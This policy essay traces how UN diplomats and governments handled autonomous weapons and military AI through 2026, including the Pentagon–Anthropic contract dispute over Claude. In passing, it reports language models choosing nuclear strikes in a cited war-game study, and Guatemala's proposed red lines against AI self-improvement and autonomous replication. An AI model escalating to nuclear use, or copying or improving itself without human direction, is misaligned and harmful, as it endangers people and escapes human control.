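How speakers described general-purpose AI is more revealing than whether they mentioned it. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, complained in 2025 that AI "hallucinates all the time", a well-known fault of language models, and then worried about what would happen if it hallucinated inside a weapon. Sierra Leone warned of generative AI embedded in lethal autonomous weapons and in nuclear command. Both governments were evidently following the new technology, but they looked for its danger in weapons, as the Geneva talks had taught diplomats to do.

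The word "control" made it easy to move between the dangers of autonomous weapons and runaway AI without clearly separating them. China said in a single sentence that AI must remain under human control, which could apply to any advanced model, and that states must prevent lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention. Belarus went further in the resumed session, which gave the floor to governments outside the Council. According to the UN transcript, its foreign minister began with self-learning weapons that might start making their own decisions, moved on to his president's warning that AI could doom humankind, and concluded that AI needs human control.

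Guatemala treated autonomous weapons and the dangers of AI development as separate subjects. Its foreign minister supported negotiations on a treaty about autonomous weapons and asked for accountability when armies use decision-support tools. He then suggested that the Council consider red lines for AI development itself and gave three examples: recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves; autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself without human direction; and help in creating weapons of mass destruction. These limits would apply to a model before anyone attached it to a weapon. The minister used the language of the Geneva talks fluently and also raised the concerns of AI safety researchers. His speech is a strong counterexample to the idea that learning about one danger keeps diplomats from recognizing the other, although one speech is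 not evidence of how many ministries were like Guatemala's.

Morocco made more practical use of disarmament. It suggested that the Council treat AI capabilities that might reach terrorists somewhat as it had treated weapons of mass destruction in Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep such weapons from non-state groups. The analogy is imperfect because people can move AI tools around the world with very little trace, which Guterres had noted in 2023 is not true of nuclear material. Still, Morocco was applying an arms-control tool to a danger that includes general-purpose models, and it hadn't taken that tool from the autonomous-weapons talks.

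The president of the European Council, António Costa, listed disinformation and cyberattacks among the dangers but called the development of lethal autonomous weapons the "most dangerous". He later praised the EU's AI Act, which regulates civilian systems. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, started with autonomous weapons, saying that in current wars human fingers are often not on the triggers. He then raised a problem that the definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't cover. Deterrence assumes that an opponent is a human being with inhibitions and an instinctive value for life, and this assumption fails if states hand strategy and diplomacy over to AI systems.

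The Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, came closest to describing the imbalance. His country had helped start the international discussion of responsible military AI. He told the Council that everyone accepts the need for safeguards on military uses. In other areas of life, he said, "that is not automatically the case", and those areas needed special attention too. He was talking about public acceptance of safeguards and did not blame the weapons talks.

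### Guterres's changing emphasis

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke at all three debates, so his statements can be compared over time. His interest in AI did not come only from weapons. In 2023 he reminded the Council that he had told the General Assembly in 2017, the year the GGE first met, that AI would have a dramatic effect on development, work and society.

In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 speech, Guterres treated general-purpose AI and autonomous weapons as parts of one large problem. He said the creators of generative AI had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI, with the International Atomic Energy Agency among its models, and announced that he would ask states to conclude a treaty by 2026 banning lethal autonomous weapons that function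 without human control or oversight.

When Guterres listed the existing "entry points" for governing AI, he put the GGE's guiding principles first, ahead of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The principles cover only autonomous weapons, but he presented them as a place to start on AI as a whole. This is modest evidence that the Geneva work had become a resource for the wider debate, and it comes from the UN's leadership, not a foreign ministry.

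In December 2024 he began his list of dangers with the battlefield. He said AI was eroding human control over the use of force, and that algorithms had reportedly helped to make life-and-death decisions. He then moved "beyond weapons systems" to disinformation, deepfakes and the energy that data centres consume. Near the end he returned to autonomous weapons and again demanded new prohibitions and restrictions by 2026. He did not repeat the warning about existential risk.

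In his 2025 speech, he named four priorities. The first was human control over the use of force, and he again asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons by the following year. The second was coherent regulation, which he discussed mostly in terms of military use, though he added that AI must never make prohibited weapons easier to acquire. The third was protecting information in conflicts, and the fourth was closing the gap in AI capacity between rich and poor countries. He did not list loss of control over advanced models, which Bengio raised a few minutes later.

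Over two years, Guterres's speeches to the Security Council moved closer to the autonomous-weapons agenda while AI models became more capable. The approaching treaty deadline gave him a good reason to press the issue. The General Assembly had also just created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue for AI governance, and he may have wanted to leave the wider questions to them and questions about force to the Council. He praised both new bodies before turning to his four priorities.

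The weapons issue still strongly shaped how he talked about control. In 2025 he told the Council that "Humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm". The line would suit a speech about superintelligence, but he used it to introduce the argument that people must decide on every use of force.

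## 2023 to mid-2026: From autonomous weapons to military AI as a whole

Members of the Security Council could discuss any kind of AI because they did not have to agree on a text. Until recently, diplomats who did have to agree on a text had worked only on autonomous weapons, as UNIDIR notes in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*. A government worried about AI in intelligence analysis or logistics had no obvious meeting at which to raise the issue until February 2023. Even then, much of the wording that diplomats used for military AI had already appeared in the talks on autonomous weapons.

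### Three summits outside the UN

That month the Netherlands invited governments, companies and researchers to The Hague for the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Dutch wanted to move the discussion beyond autonomous weapons, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. Each government decides for itself whether to endorse a summit's closing document, so one objector cannot stop the rest. But these documents are not binding, even on the governments that endorse them.

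More than 50 governments, including the United States and China, backed the "Call to Action" from the first REAIM summit, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (Harjani and Liu, 2026). At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 63 governments adopted a "Blueprint for Action". Palayer and Bruun write in the *SIPRI Yearbook 2025* that the United States was among them, but that China, India and Israel attended without adopting it. South Korea did not invite Russia, because of the invasion of Ukraine.

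Support fell at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. On the day, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the "Pathways to Action", according to Dawn's copy of the Reuters story *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026). Harjani and Liu found 40 endorsing governments three weeks later, and an undated list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45. About two thirds of the 45 are European, four are African and three are Latin American. The United States and China are not on the list, and neither are Brazil, Mexico and Costa Rica, which had all pressed for new rules on autonomous weapons.

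The text that REAIM (2026) published probably put off few governments, because its commitments are voluntary and governments need to share information only where this is consistent with national security. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Harjani and Liu add that the summit lost momentum because it was delayed from 2025. They reject the suggestion that new UN resolutions on military AI drew governments away, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored those resolutions. This shows that those two countries did not see the resolutions as rivals to the summit, but other governments may still have preferred the UN version.

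### The American declaration

At the Hague summit, the United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which has ten principles. Few governments endorsed the first version, which also referred to AI in nuclear command and control. Some governments thought this would make nuclear weapons look legitimate. The United States removed the reference and relaunched the declaration in November 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024.

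Endorsing states met in Washington in March 2024 and formed three working groups, according to Palayer and Bruun. One covered testing, safeguards against errors and ways for people to override a system. Another covered training and auditable documentation. The third covered legal reviews, bias and oversight by senior officials, which also appears in the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. This work was more practical than most of what the GGE did, since officials could compare test methods without first agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is. By mid-2026 the United States had suspended its efforts, Just Security reports, despite considerable support among like-minded states.

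### Lavender and Gospel

In the spring of 2024, press reports about the war in Gaza gave diplomats a case that did not fit their description of an autonomous weapon. According to the allegations summarised in *Military AI Governance* (Liu, 2024), the Israeli military trained a system called Lavender on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad so that it could recognise characteristics associated with them. Lavender then allegedly combined intercepted chat messages, social media data and other intelligence to estimate how likely a person was to belong to either group. A second system, the Gospel, allegedly identified buildings that militants used.

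People still decided whether to attack. But critics blamed Lavender for many civilian casualties and alleged that its operators were only a "rubber stamp". The Israeli military denied at the time that it used AI to predict whether someone was a militant, and described its software as an aid to analysts.

If the allegations are accurate, the mistakes would happen differently from the ones delegates had studied, such as a loitering munition misidentifying a bus as a missile launcher and attacking it. A recommendation tool that misidentifies a teacher as a militant causes harm only if people accept its output and act on it. An analyst might add the teacher to a target list, a planner might schedule the strike and a pilot might drop the bomb, each assuming that somebody else had checked the identification.

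*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) explains this with a four-part model of targeting. Commanders set goals, staff draw up target lists and choose means of attack, a unit carries out the mission, and somebody assesses the result. An autonomous weapon operates only during the mission. Decision support can influence the choice of targets weeks earlier, and the main danger is that people defer to it. Decision support also makes blame harder to assign, because investigators may struggle to reconstruct why a name was on the list.

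The move towards military AI as a whole began before the reports from Gaza, since the Hague summit and the first American declaration came before the war began in October 2023. But the reports probably influenced which other use of AI got attention first. Five months after the Lavender story, the governments in Seoul agreed to look beyond AI-enabled weapons, and they named decision support for combat operations first, ahead of cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. Blanchard and Bruun attribute much of policymakers' interest in decision-support software to its reported use in Gaza and in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

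### Did "killer robots" narrow the debate?

Liu, a researcher in Singapore, argued in June 2024 that the image that had once mobilised governments was now distorting and narrowing their discussion of military AI. In her account, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had been so successful that people came to equate autonomous weapons with military AI, even though an autonomous weapon need not contain any AI. Observers then mistakenly called Lavender an autonomous weapon.

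Someone who thinks that Lavender attacks people by itself will demand a human in the loop, but the army can answer that it already has one. It would be more useful to ask how long the officer had to decide, what he could see besides the machine's score, and whether he ever said no. Liu thinks the accountability gap may be smaller for decision support because a person makes the decision. That seems too optimistic if the person merely approves the machine's recommendations, and she partly concedes this when she warns that such an operator becomes redundant.

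The image seems to have confused the debate more than it closed it. In her main example, the people who misnamed Lavender had at least noticed it, perhaps because the campaign had taught them to look for machines in targeting. Governments also included decision support in the Seoul document less than three months after her commentary appeared.

Governments' written submissions are better evidence for Liu's argument. When Guterres asked for views on autonomous weapons for a 2024 report, 73 states replied. A year later he asked about military AI, with a specific focus on areas other than autonomous weapons, and 31 states replied. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in the *SIPRI Yearbook 2026*, infer that states have more capacity to address autonomous weapons, or at least more developed positions on them. That is plausible, because ministries had ten years of earlier statements on autonomous weapons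 to draw on. But a new subject would have attracted fewer replies anyway, so the gap doesn't show that the debate on autonomous weapons held back the one on military AI.

In February 2025 SIPRI's researchers set out the case for caution. Besides the risk of sending the GGE back to arguing over definitions, they warned that adding topics would mean more meeting time or shallower discussion, that some governments would struggle to staff the extra work, and that parallel talks might produce incompatible rules. They also valued the GGE as one of the few places where the major powers still discussed arms control, and thought a wider process might weaken those powers' support for it.

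These are reasons not to widen the GGE, but Liu had not proposed doing so. She wanted Singapore to raise decision support at the REAIM summits and elsewhere, and to train officials in the legal problems. SIPRI's warning about staff applies to that plan, but most of its warning about definitions does not.

Blanchard and Bruun, also at SIPRI, compared three options that June. States could add decision support to the weapons talks and use the expertise there. But the GGE mostly avoids discussing particular technologies, so delegates might overlook the features of AI that cause problems and what regulators had learned about AI in hospitals and policing. States could instead create a separate process, but its rules might contradict those for weapons, because the same equipment may be decision support in one mode and an autonomous weapon in another. Or they could leave decision support within the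 general subject of military AI, which is flexible but tends to produce vague commitments. By mid-2026 governments had mostly taken this third option. Yet after confidential interviews with state representatives from every UN region, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) concluded in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* that states might be missing an opportunity to align the weapons talks with the wider discussion of military AI.

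### Why the Geneva draft still covered only weapons

The GGE meanwhile worked on its "rolling text", a draft that the chair updated as the talks went on. Lavender, as the press described it, fell outside the draft because, like any target-recommendation tool, it does not carry out attacks itself and passes its results to a person.

Several delegations wanted the draft's description of an autonomous weapon to be even narrower. India, Japan and Singapore insisted that it cover only systems that identify, select and engage a target, because they feared that dropping "identify" might extend it to guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and Britain replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal", which most others wanted to delete, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin report. Governments that worried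 about covering guided missiles were unlikely to accept a description that also covered software for analysts.

In 2023 Palestine proposed the idea of "nominal human input", which might have brought the two subjects closer. The phrase presumably refers to a person who contributes little, such as an officer who approves every target within seconds. If nominal input did not count as intervention, a weapon could be autonomous even though somebody had pressed a button. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3*, Panama complained in 2024 that a new draft had dropped both this phrase and "human intervention", although most of the room supported them. If the draft had kept "nominal human input", it might have covered a drone whose operator merely confirms what a target list proposes, though probably not a target list with no link to a weapon.

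Delegates used many other terms for the human role. *Human Control Deadlocks on the GGE on LAWS*, an InterAgency Institute project funded by the Stop Killer Robots campaign, used 23 search terms, from "human command" to "human validation", to find what delegations had said about human control in 2024. Many states also agreed in principle. *Because We Take Our Values to War* reports that 89 per cent of the state submissions it covers, as of mid-2024, stressed meaningful human control over the use of force.

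The chair tried to settle the matter with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Most states liked it in 2025 because it combined "judgment", the American term, with "control", the campaigners' term, but they disagreed about its legal force. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross argued that humanitarian law already requires such control, at least implicitly. The United States considered it useful guidance on how to obey the law. An army that fields a weapon without this control is already breaking the law on the first view, but on the American view it could comply in another way.

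The draft also dropped an earlier requirement that the effects of these weapons be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked the group to restore it. The requirement would have mattered for modern AI because machine-learning systems are particularly hard to trace and explain, as experts had warned delegates in 2018. In 2024 Austria, Mexico, Pakistan and Palestine had argued that a weapon nobody can explain or trace would breach the law, but the United States had disagreed.

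### The General Assembly takes up military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea also took military AI to the General Assembly, which had not considered it as a separate subject before its 2024 session. On 24 December 2024 the Assembly adopted their resolution by 159 votes to 2. Russia and North Korea voted against, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. Russia complained that the resolution would fragment existing talks such as the GGE, left key terms unclear and reflected the views of a group that had not included everyone.

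A year later the Assembly had three related resolutions to vote on. The figures for the nuclear resolution are from the First Committee vote.

| Subject, 2025 | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons (80/57) | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| AI in the military domain (80/58) | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command systems (80/23) | 115 | 8 | 44 |

The resolution on military AI won slightly more support than the one on autonomous weapons. China, Poland and Türkiye abstained on autonomous weapons but voted for the military AI resolution, which Poland and Türkiye also co-sponsored. The difference is probably due to what the Assembly sought in each. In the weapons resolution, it called on the CCW's parties to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations", while resolution 80/58, on military AI, only committed states to three days of informal talks.

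The United States voted against all three, although it had supported the 2024 resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI. It objected that the military AI resolution could lead towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). At the Security Council that September, the White House's technology director had made much the same complaint about AI governance in general. The change of administration is the better explanation for the US reversal, because Washington turned against the autonomous weapons resolution in the same year. But by calling the subject AI, the sponsors of the military AI resolution may also have drawn it into the wider dispute over AI governance.

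Diplomats were also widening the discussion of autonomous weapons themselves. In May 2025, 96 states attended two days of consultations in New York. Many welcomed the chance to discuss police use of them and their spread to armed groups, which had both received little attention in Geneva.

### What the drafters kept and what they added

The two texts below set out the wider subject in most detail. The GGE's eleven principles show where the drafters started.

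| | GGE principles, 2019 | UN General Assembly, 2024 | REAIM, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Technologies in the area of LAWS | All military AI, but no civilian AI | All military AI, with decision support named |
| Human role | Human responsibility and "human–machine interaction" | "Human judgment and control over the use of force", in the preamble | Decision support should not replace human judgement. Involvement depends on context |
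| Life cycle | Responsibility throughout | Eleven stages, from pre-design to decommissioning | The whole cycle, with audit trails and incident reports |
| Nuclear command | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| General-purpose models | Absent | Absent | Only future AGI and superintelligence |

Much of the A Coruña document matches the 2019 principles almost point by point. Both say that people, not machines, bear responsibility, that commanders need clear chains of command, that lawyers should review new weapons, and that armed forces should assess risks before deployment and protect their systems from terrorists. Anyone writing rules for military technology might include legal reviews and testing, so these overlaps alone are weak evidence that the earlier talks shaped the document. The warning against "accountability gaps" is stronger evidence, because that phrase had long been used in the debate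 over autonomous weapons. The processes were also closely linked. A Dutch ambassador chaired the GGE while his government supported REAIM and sponsored the resolutions, and both new texts refer to the GGE's work.

The General Assembly's resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) also avoids the old dispute between "judgment" and "control" by using both words. Both appear in the preamble, as an example of a safeguard that states should adopt, so no operative paragraph depends on them.

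At A Coruña, governments listed the operator's training and fatigue among the things that determine how much human involvement is enough. This fits the experience of the air-defence crews, who had a formal veto but little basis for using it. The governments also called for documentation that would let investigators trace a decision, so a voluntary text preserved some of what the GGE had cut from its draft.

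The list of dangers also grew. In 2024 the Assembly named arms races, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict. The governments at A Coruña suggested arrangements for communicating in a crisis to reduce the risk of escalation. If two navies' patrol boats clashed by accident, a telephone line between their headquarters might do more to prevent escalation than another human in the loop.

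Diplomats' treatment of responsibility changed much less. Governments invited companies to work on interfaces and promised to tell them about the REAIM principles, but set no duties for the companies that build the models. The new texts therefore mostly extended how the Geneva talks had framed the issue, applying human judgement and state responsibility to more kinds of software and adding better ways to test it. They changed that framing where they treated a person's reliance on a machine, or an accidental war, as a problem in its own right.

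### General-purpose models at the edge of the texts

If an army buys a commercial language model for its planning staff, a company has already designed, trained and tested that model in the civilian domain. The army has little influence over this work before it signs the contract. The Assembly's resolution covers military AI from "pre-design" onwards but excludes the civilian domain, while the mandates of the UN's new scientific panel and annual dialogue on AI cover only non-military uses. Officials in each process could reasonably leave part of the model's history to the other.

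The governments at Seoul came closer to addressing a danger posed by the models themselves when they agreed on the need to prevent AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. AI companies test their models for this kind of misuse. Three months later, the sponsors of the UN resolution carried over much of the Seoul document but left out the point about weapons of mass destruction, as Palayer and Bruun note.

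At A Coruña the governments mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and artificial superintelligence, which would surpass them. They were writing about testing, and said states should anticipate that capabilities might advance faster than the methods for checking them. AI safety researchers share this concern, and its appearance in a text on military AI shows that some of their vocabulary had reached these diplomats. But the governments drew no separate duty from it, and the document never mentions the language models that armed forces could already buy.

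A plainer clause, in which governments agreed to promote testing that ties each system to defined uses, may be more useful. For a general-purpose model, this would mean testing it separately for summarising reports and for proposing targets, and perhaps approving only the first. An army that took the clause seriously could not assume a model was safe for targeting just because it had worked well on office tasks.

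### Nuclear weapons and the missing clause

Neither the General Assembly's resolution on military AI nor the A Coruña document contains a clause on human control of nuclear launch, although launch looks like the easiest case for requiring it. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use them.

Some states resisted the American clause in 2023 because they feared it would legitimise nuclear weapons. Harjani and Liu argue that nuclear-armed states, by contrast, object because they do not want others to set conditions on their arsenals. An expert commission created by the REAIM process recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the governments at A Coruña did not take this up.

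Supporters of such a rule put it in a separate resolution in 2025. It calls on nuclear-armed states to ensure that humans, not machines, have ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons, and encourages governments to study the risks together. One risk is that false or corrupted data could lead commanders to launch hastily. Human control had broad support as a general phrase, but every nuclear-armed state voted against the resolution or abstained.

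### Geneva, June 2026

The talks that the Assembly had ordered took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The mandate that UNODA published opened them to all UN members, international organisations, companies, academics and campaigners. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin think states chose Geneva over New York partly to use the expertise that a decade of weapons talks had built up there.

According to Just Security, most states wanted a new UN process, and many preferred an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. Several thought it should deal with particular topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems, rather than military AI in general. The meeting could not create such a group. Its formal product was to be a factual summary for the First Committee.

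The United States stayed away. Russia attended and said it could accept a dialogue if it worked by consensus and included all the major powers. It suggested holding the dialogue in the UN Disarmament Commission, where any member can block an outcome. The Commission had been unable to meet formally that year because the United States objected to discussing emerging technologies. China supported a new process and accused the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies. The accusation was partly meant to criticize an absent rival, but it also extended the discussion, which had mostly concerned armies' use of AI models, to the companies that make them.

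UNIDIR opened a permanent centre on AI, peace and security in Geneva, and Kenya offered to host a fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027. The decision about a UN working group had to wait. The First Committee would meet in October, but the CCW's parties would not decide the future of the GGE until November. Supporters of a working group could ask for one in October, before they knew whether the weapons talks would continue, or wait and risk losing a year.

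## 2026: General-purpose models in war and the year's diplomatic decisions

In February 2026, governments at A Coruña endorsed voluntary principles for military AI. That same month, the US Department of Defense was arguing with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, over what the company's language model, Claude, may do in a war. The department had used Claude since 2024. Much of the argument in Washington used terms that diplomats had been disputing in Geneva for twelve years.

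### The dispute over Claude

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Military and intelligence staff used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. According to press reports, they also used it in the raid of 3 January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

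The two sides disagree about what followed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later court opinion at length, reports that an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood the episode.

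That January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Amodei refused on 26 February. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, kept two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. (The department now also calls itself the Department of War.)

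A few hours earlier, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had denied wanting either. He called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the department did not want AI weapons "that operate without human involvement", Common Dreams reported. So the two sides professed roughly the same aim on weapons but disagreed over whether a supplier could hold the government to it.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (Peacock, 2026) reproduces a post in which Hegseth wrote that the military must have "full, unrestricted access" to the models for every lawful purpose. He also announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that the government had historically reserved this label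 for adversaries and had never publicly applied it to an American firm.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same day. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* summarises press reports that, within hours of Hegseth's announcement, American forces were relying on Claude in their operations against Iran. They used it through the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the contractor Palantir, to assess intelligence, plan strikes and simulate battles. The department evidently couldn't replace the model immediately, and on 6 March its chief information officer gave staff up to 180 days to remove it.

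### Geneva's vocabulary in a contract

Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that leave people out of the loop and automate "selecting and engaging targets". The wording is very close to that of the Pentagon's 2012 directive, so Anthropic may well have taken it from there rather than from the Geneva talks, which had borrowed from the same directive.

His reasons were closer to the American government's position than to the campaigners', and he did not ask for a ban. He thought that such weapons might "prove critical for our national defense" but that current models were too unreliable to power them, and he offered to help the department improve their reliability. A sufficiently reliable model would remove that objection, but he also said the weapons would need oversight and guardrails that did not yet exist.

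OpenAI announced a broader limit than the one in its contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among the company's red lines. The contract lets the department use the system for all lawful purposes. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

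It is not clear that any American policy requires human control. The directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Congressional Research Service explains does not mean manual control of the weapon. In 2019 the US delegation in Geneva insisted on removing the stand-alone phrase "human control" from the GGE's report. If the phrase means in the contract what it meant to those delegates, the clause may forbid very little. OpenAI could reply that both parties meant the phrase more loosely, to include judgment, but the clause it published does not define the phrase.

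The phrase "all lawful purposes" has a similar problem, because governments in the GGE disagreed about whether humanitarian law already requires human control. The answer affects what a company has agreed to, though the argument had looked rather academic in Geneva. If the law requires human control, the contract excludes any weapon without it. If the law does not, as the United States held, the contract may allow such a weapon.

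OpenAI also said that its contract refers to the laws and policies on autonomous weapons as they stood when it signed, so that later changes could not loosen the limits. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) disagree in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, citing the contract's wording, Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contract law. The published text gives them some support, because it dates the Pentagon's directive (25 January 2023) only in a sentence about testing and gives no date in the sentence about human control. The defence secretary can still change the directive, though Congress requires him to report changes within 30 days.

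Besides relying on wording, the company supplied the model only over the cloud, ran its own safety software and assigned security-cleared engineers to the work. An executive argued that a weapon must run its model on board to be autonomous, so a model in a data centre could not power an autonomous weapon. This argument is convincing for a drone that hunts radars along a coast and has lost its radio link. But a drone with a working link could send pictures to a distant computer and receive a target. The GGE's draft covers a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology, which could presumably include that computer.

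OpenAI described its own engineers as "in the loop". In the weapons talks, the phrase had meant a person who must approve each attack. A supplier's engineer who monitors a cloud service does not approve each attack, and may know nothing about a particular strike.

The limits look much alike when one applies them to a model that proposes targets to an officer.

| | What the wording covers | A model that proposes targets to an officer |
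|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive | Weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention | Not an autonomous weapon |
| Anthropic's exception | Weapons that take people out of the loop entirely | Allowed |
| OpenAI's contract | Independent direction of autonomous weapons, where rules require human control | Allowed |
| GGE draft, December 2025 | Systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention | Not an autonomous weapon |

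### What "human in the loop" left out

According to the Congressional Research Service, there was no public evidence as of April 2026 that the department was using Claude, or any other frontier model, inside an autonomous weapon. Claude's reported work in Iran was decision support, which neither of Anthropic's exceptions covered. The year's most prominent public argument about AI in war was therefore partly about a use that may not yet have existed. Amodei did not object to decision support, and he listed operational planning among the things Anthropic was proud to supply.

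One critic had objected to this before Hegseth announced the designation. *The information space around military AI is being weaponized against us*, an essay in a newsletter on information warfare, describes the debate as "issue substitution", in which people argued about the manageable question of whether a person should stay in the loop. This took the place of the harder question of whether advanced models should have any part in military decisions, and who was entitled to decide that. Congress had passed no detailed law on the subject, so an official and a chief executive were settling it in a contract.

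The essay argues against relying on a human in the loop, citing first experiments on automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine. In one, operators using apparently reliable automation noticed only about 30 per cent of its failures. In another, 39 of 40 participants followed a faulty recommendation they could have checked. The essay also cites a war-game study in which language models chose nuclear strikes in about 95 per cent of runs when their objectives were loosely defined.

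These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the essay doesn't identify the automation experiments or explain how closely they resemble a military headquarters. A game with loose objectives is also a poor guide to what a model would propose under a real commander's orders. The experience of air-defence crews in earlier decades is a better warning, because they were soldiers with live weapons. But planners who have two days to study a strike have far more opportunity to catch an error than a crew with six seconds.

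The essay is more persuasive when it argues that a model can narrow the options before a person chooses. Suppose a staff officer asks a model for ways to respond to an attack on a patrol boat, and it offers three air strikes of different sizes. The officer rejects the largest and approves the smallest. The officer has made a real choice, perhaps a careful one, but nobody considered a protest note or a telephone call because the model did not list them, and a rule requiring human approval would not prevent that.

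It also weakens Anthropic's own distinction. If a model is too unreliable to choose and attack a target, its mistakes also matter when it recommends one, and the only safeguard is the person who reads the recommendation. Anthropic could fairly answer that a fallible check is better than none, but that leaves open how good the check has to be. Governments at A Coruña had begun to address that question when they listed an operator's training and fatigue.

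The essay goes too far in suggesting, without evidence, that somebody engineered the debate. The public talked about two exceptions because the Pentagon had demanded their removal. The debate also covered issues other than weapons. When OpenAI revised its agreement on 2 March, the new language addressed surveillance of Americans, not weapons.

Governments had included decision support in the Seoul document in 2024 and again in the A Coruña document, so by 2026 their texts on military AI covered more than the argument in Washington did. Whatever else the Geneva talks had done to diplomats' understanding, they had not left diplomats behind the American officials and executives who were buying and selling the models.

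### The developer's hand on the model

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, and on 9 March the company challenged him in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked one designation in March and struck it down in August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). She also saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026).

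The appeals court in Washington sided with the Department of War on the second designation, which rested on a 2018 procurement law. In April it refused to suspend the designation. That order, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduced, traced the dispute to Anthropic's refusal to "contractually authorize" mass domestic surveillance or "lethal autonomous warfare". On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the department. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

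The law covers the risk that somebody will "manipulate" a product to stop it working. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote kill switch. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He accepted that Anthropic meant well but thought its motives irrelevant. He concluded that the department "reasonably feared" the company might prevent Claude from performing tasks the department considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

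Delegates in Geneva had mostly discussed control as a relationship between a commander and a weapon. The anti-tank shell they examined in 2018 behaves as its maker designed it to, and an army can store it for fifteen years. Anthropic, however, keeps producing new versions of Claude, and a new version may refuse a request that the old one accepted. The developer therefore still has some influence over what an army can do long after the sale. The majority saw this as a security risk, but someone who distrusts the army might see it as a safeguard, though no voter or court has authorised it.

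Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had been worried about sabotage and deceit, not about "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or be called a threat to national security. Hiebert cites Luke Barnes, a researcher at New York University, who feared a race to the bottom in which contracts go to the firms most willing to drop their limits.

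OpenAI's actions only partly fit that prediction. It took the work on the day Anthropic lost it and accepted the "all lawful purposes" language. But it kept several technical limits, asked the government to offer the same terms to OpenAI's competitors, and said publicly that Anthropic should not be designated.

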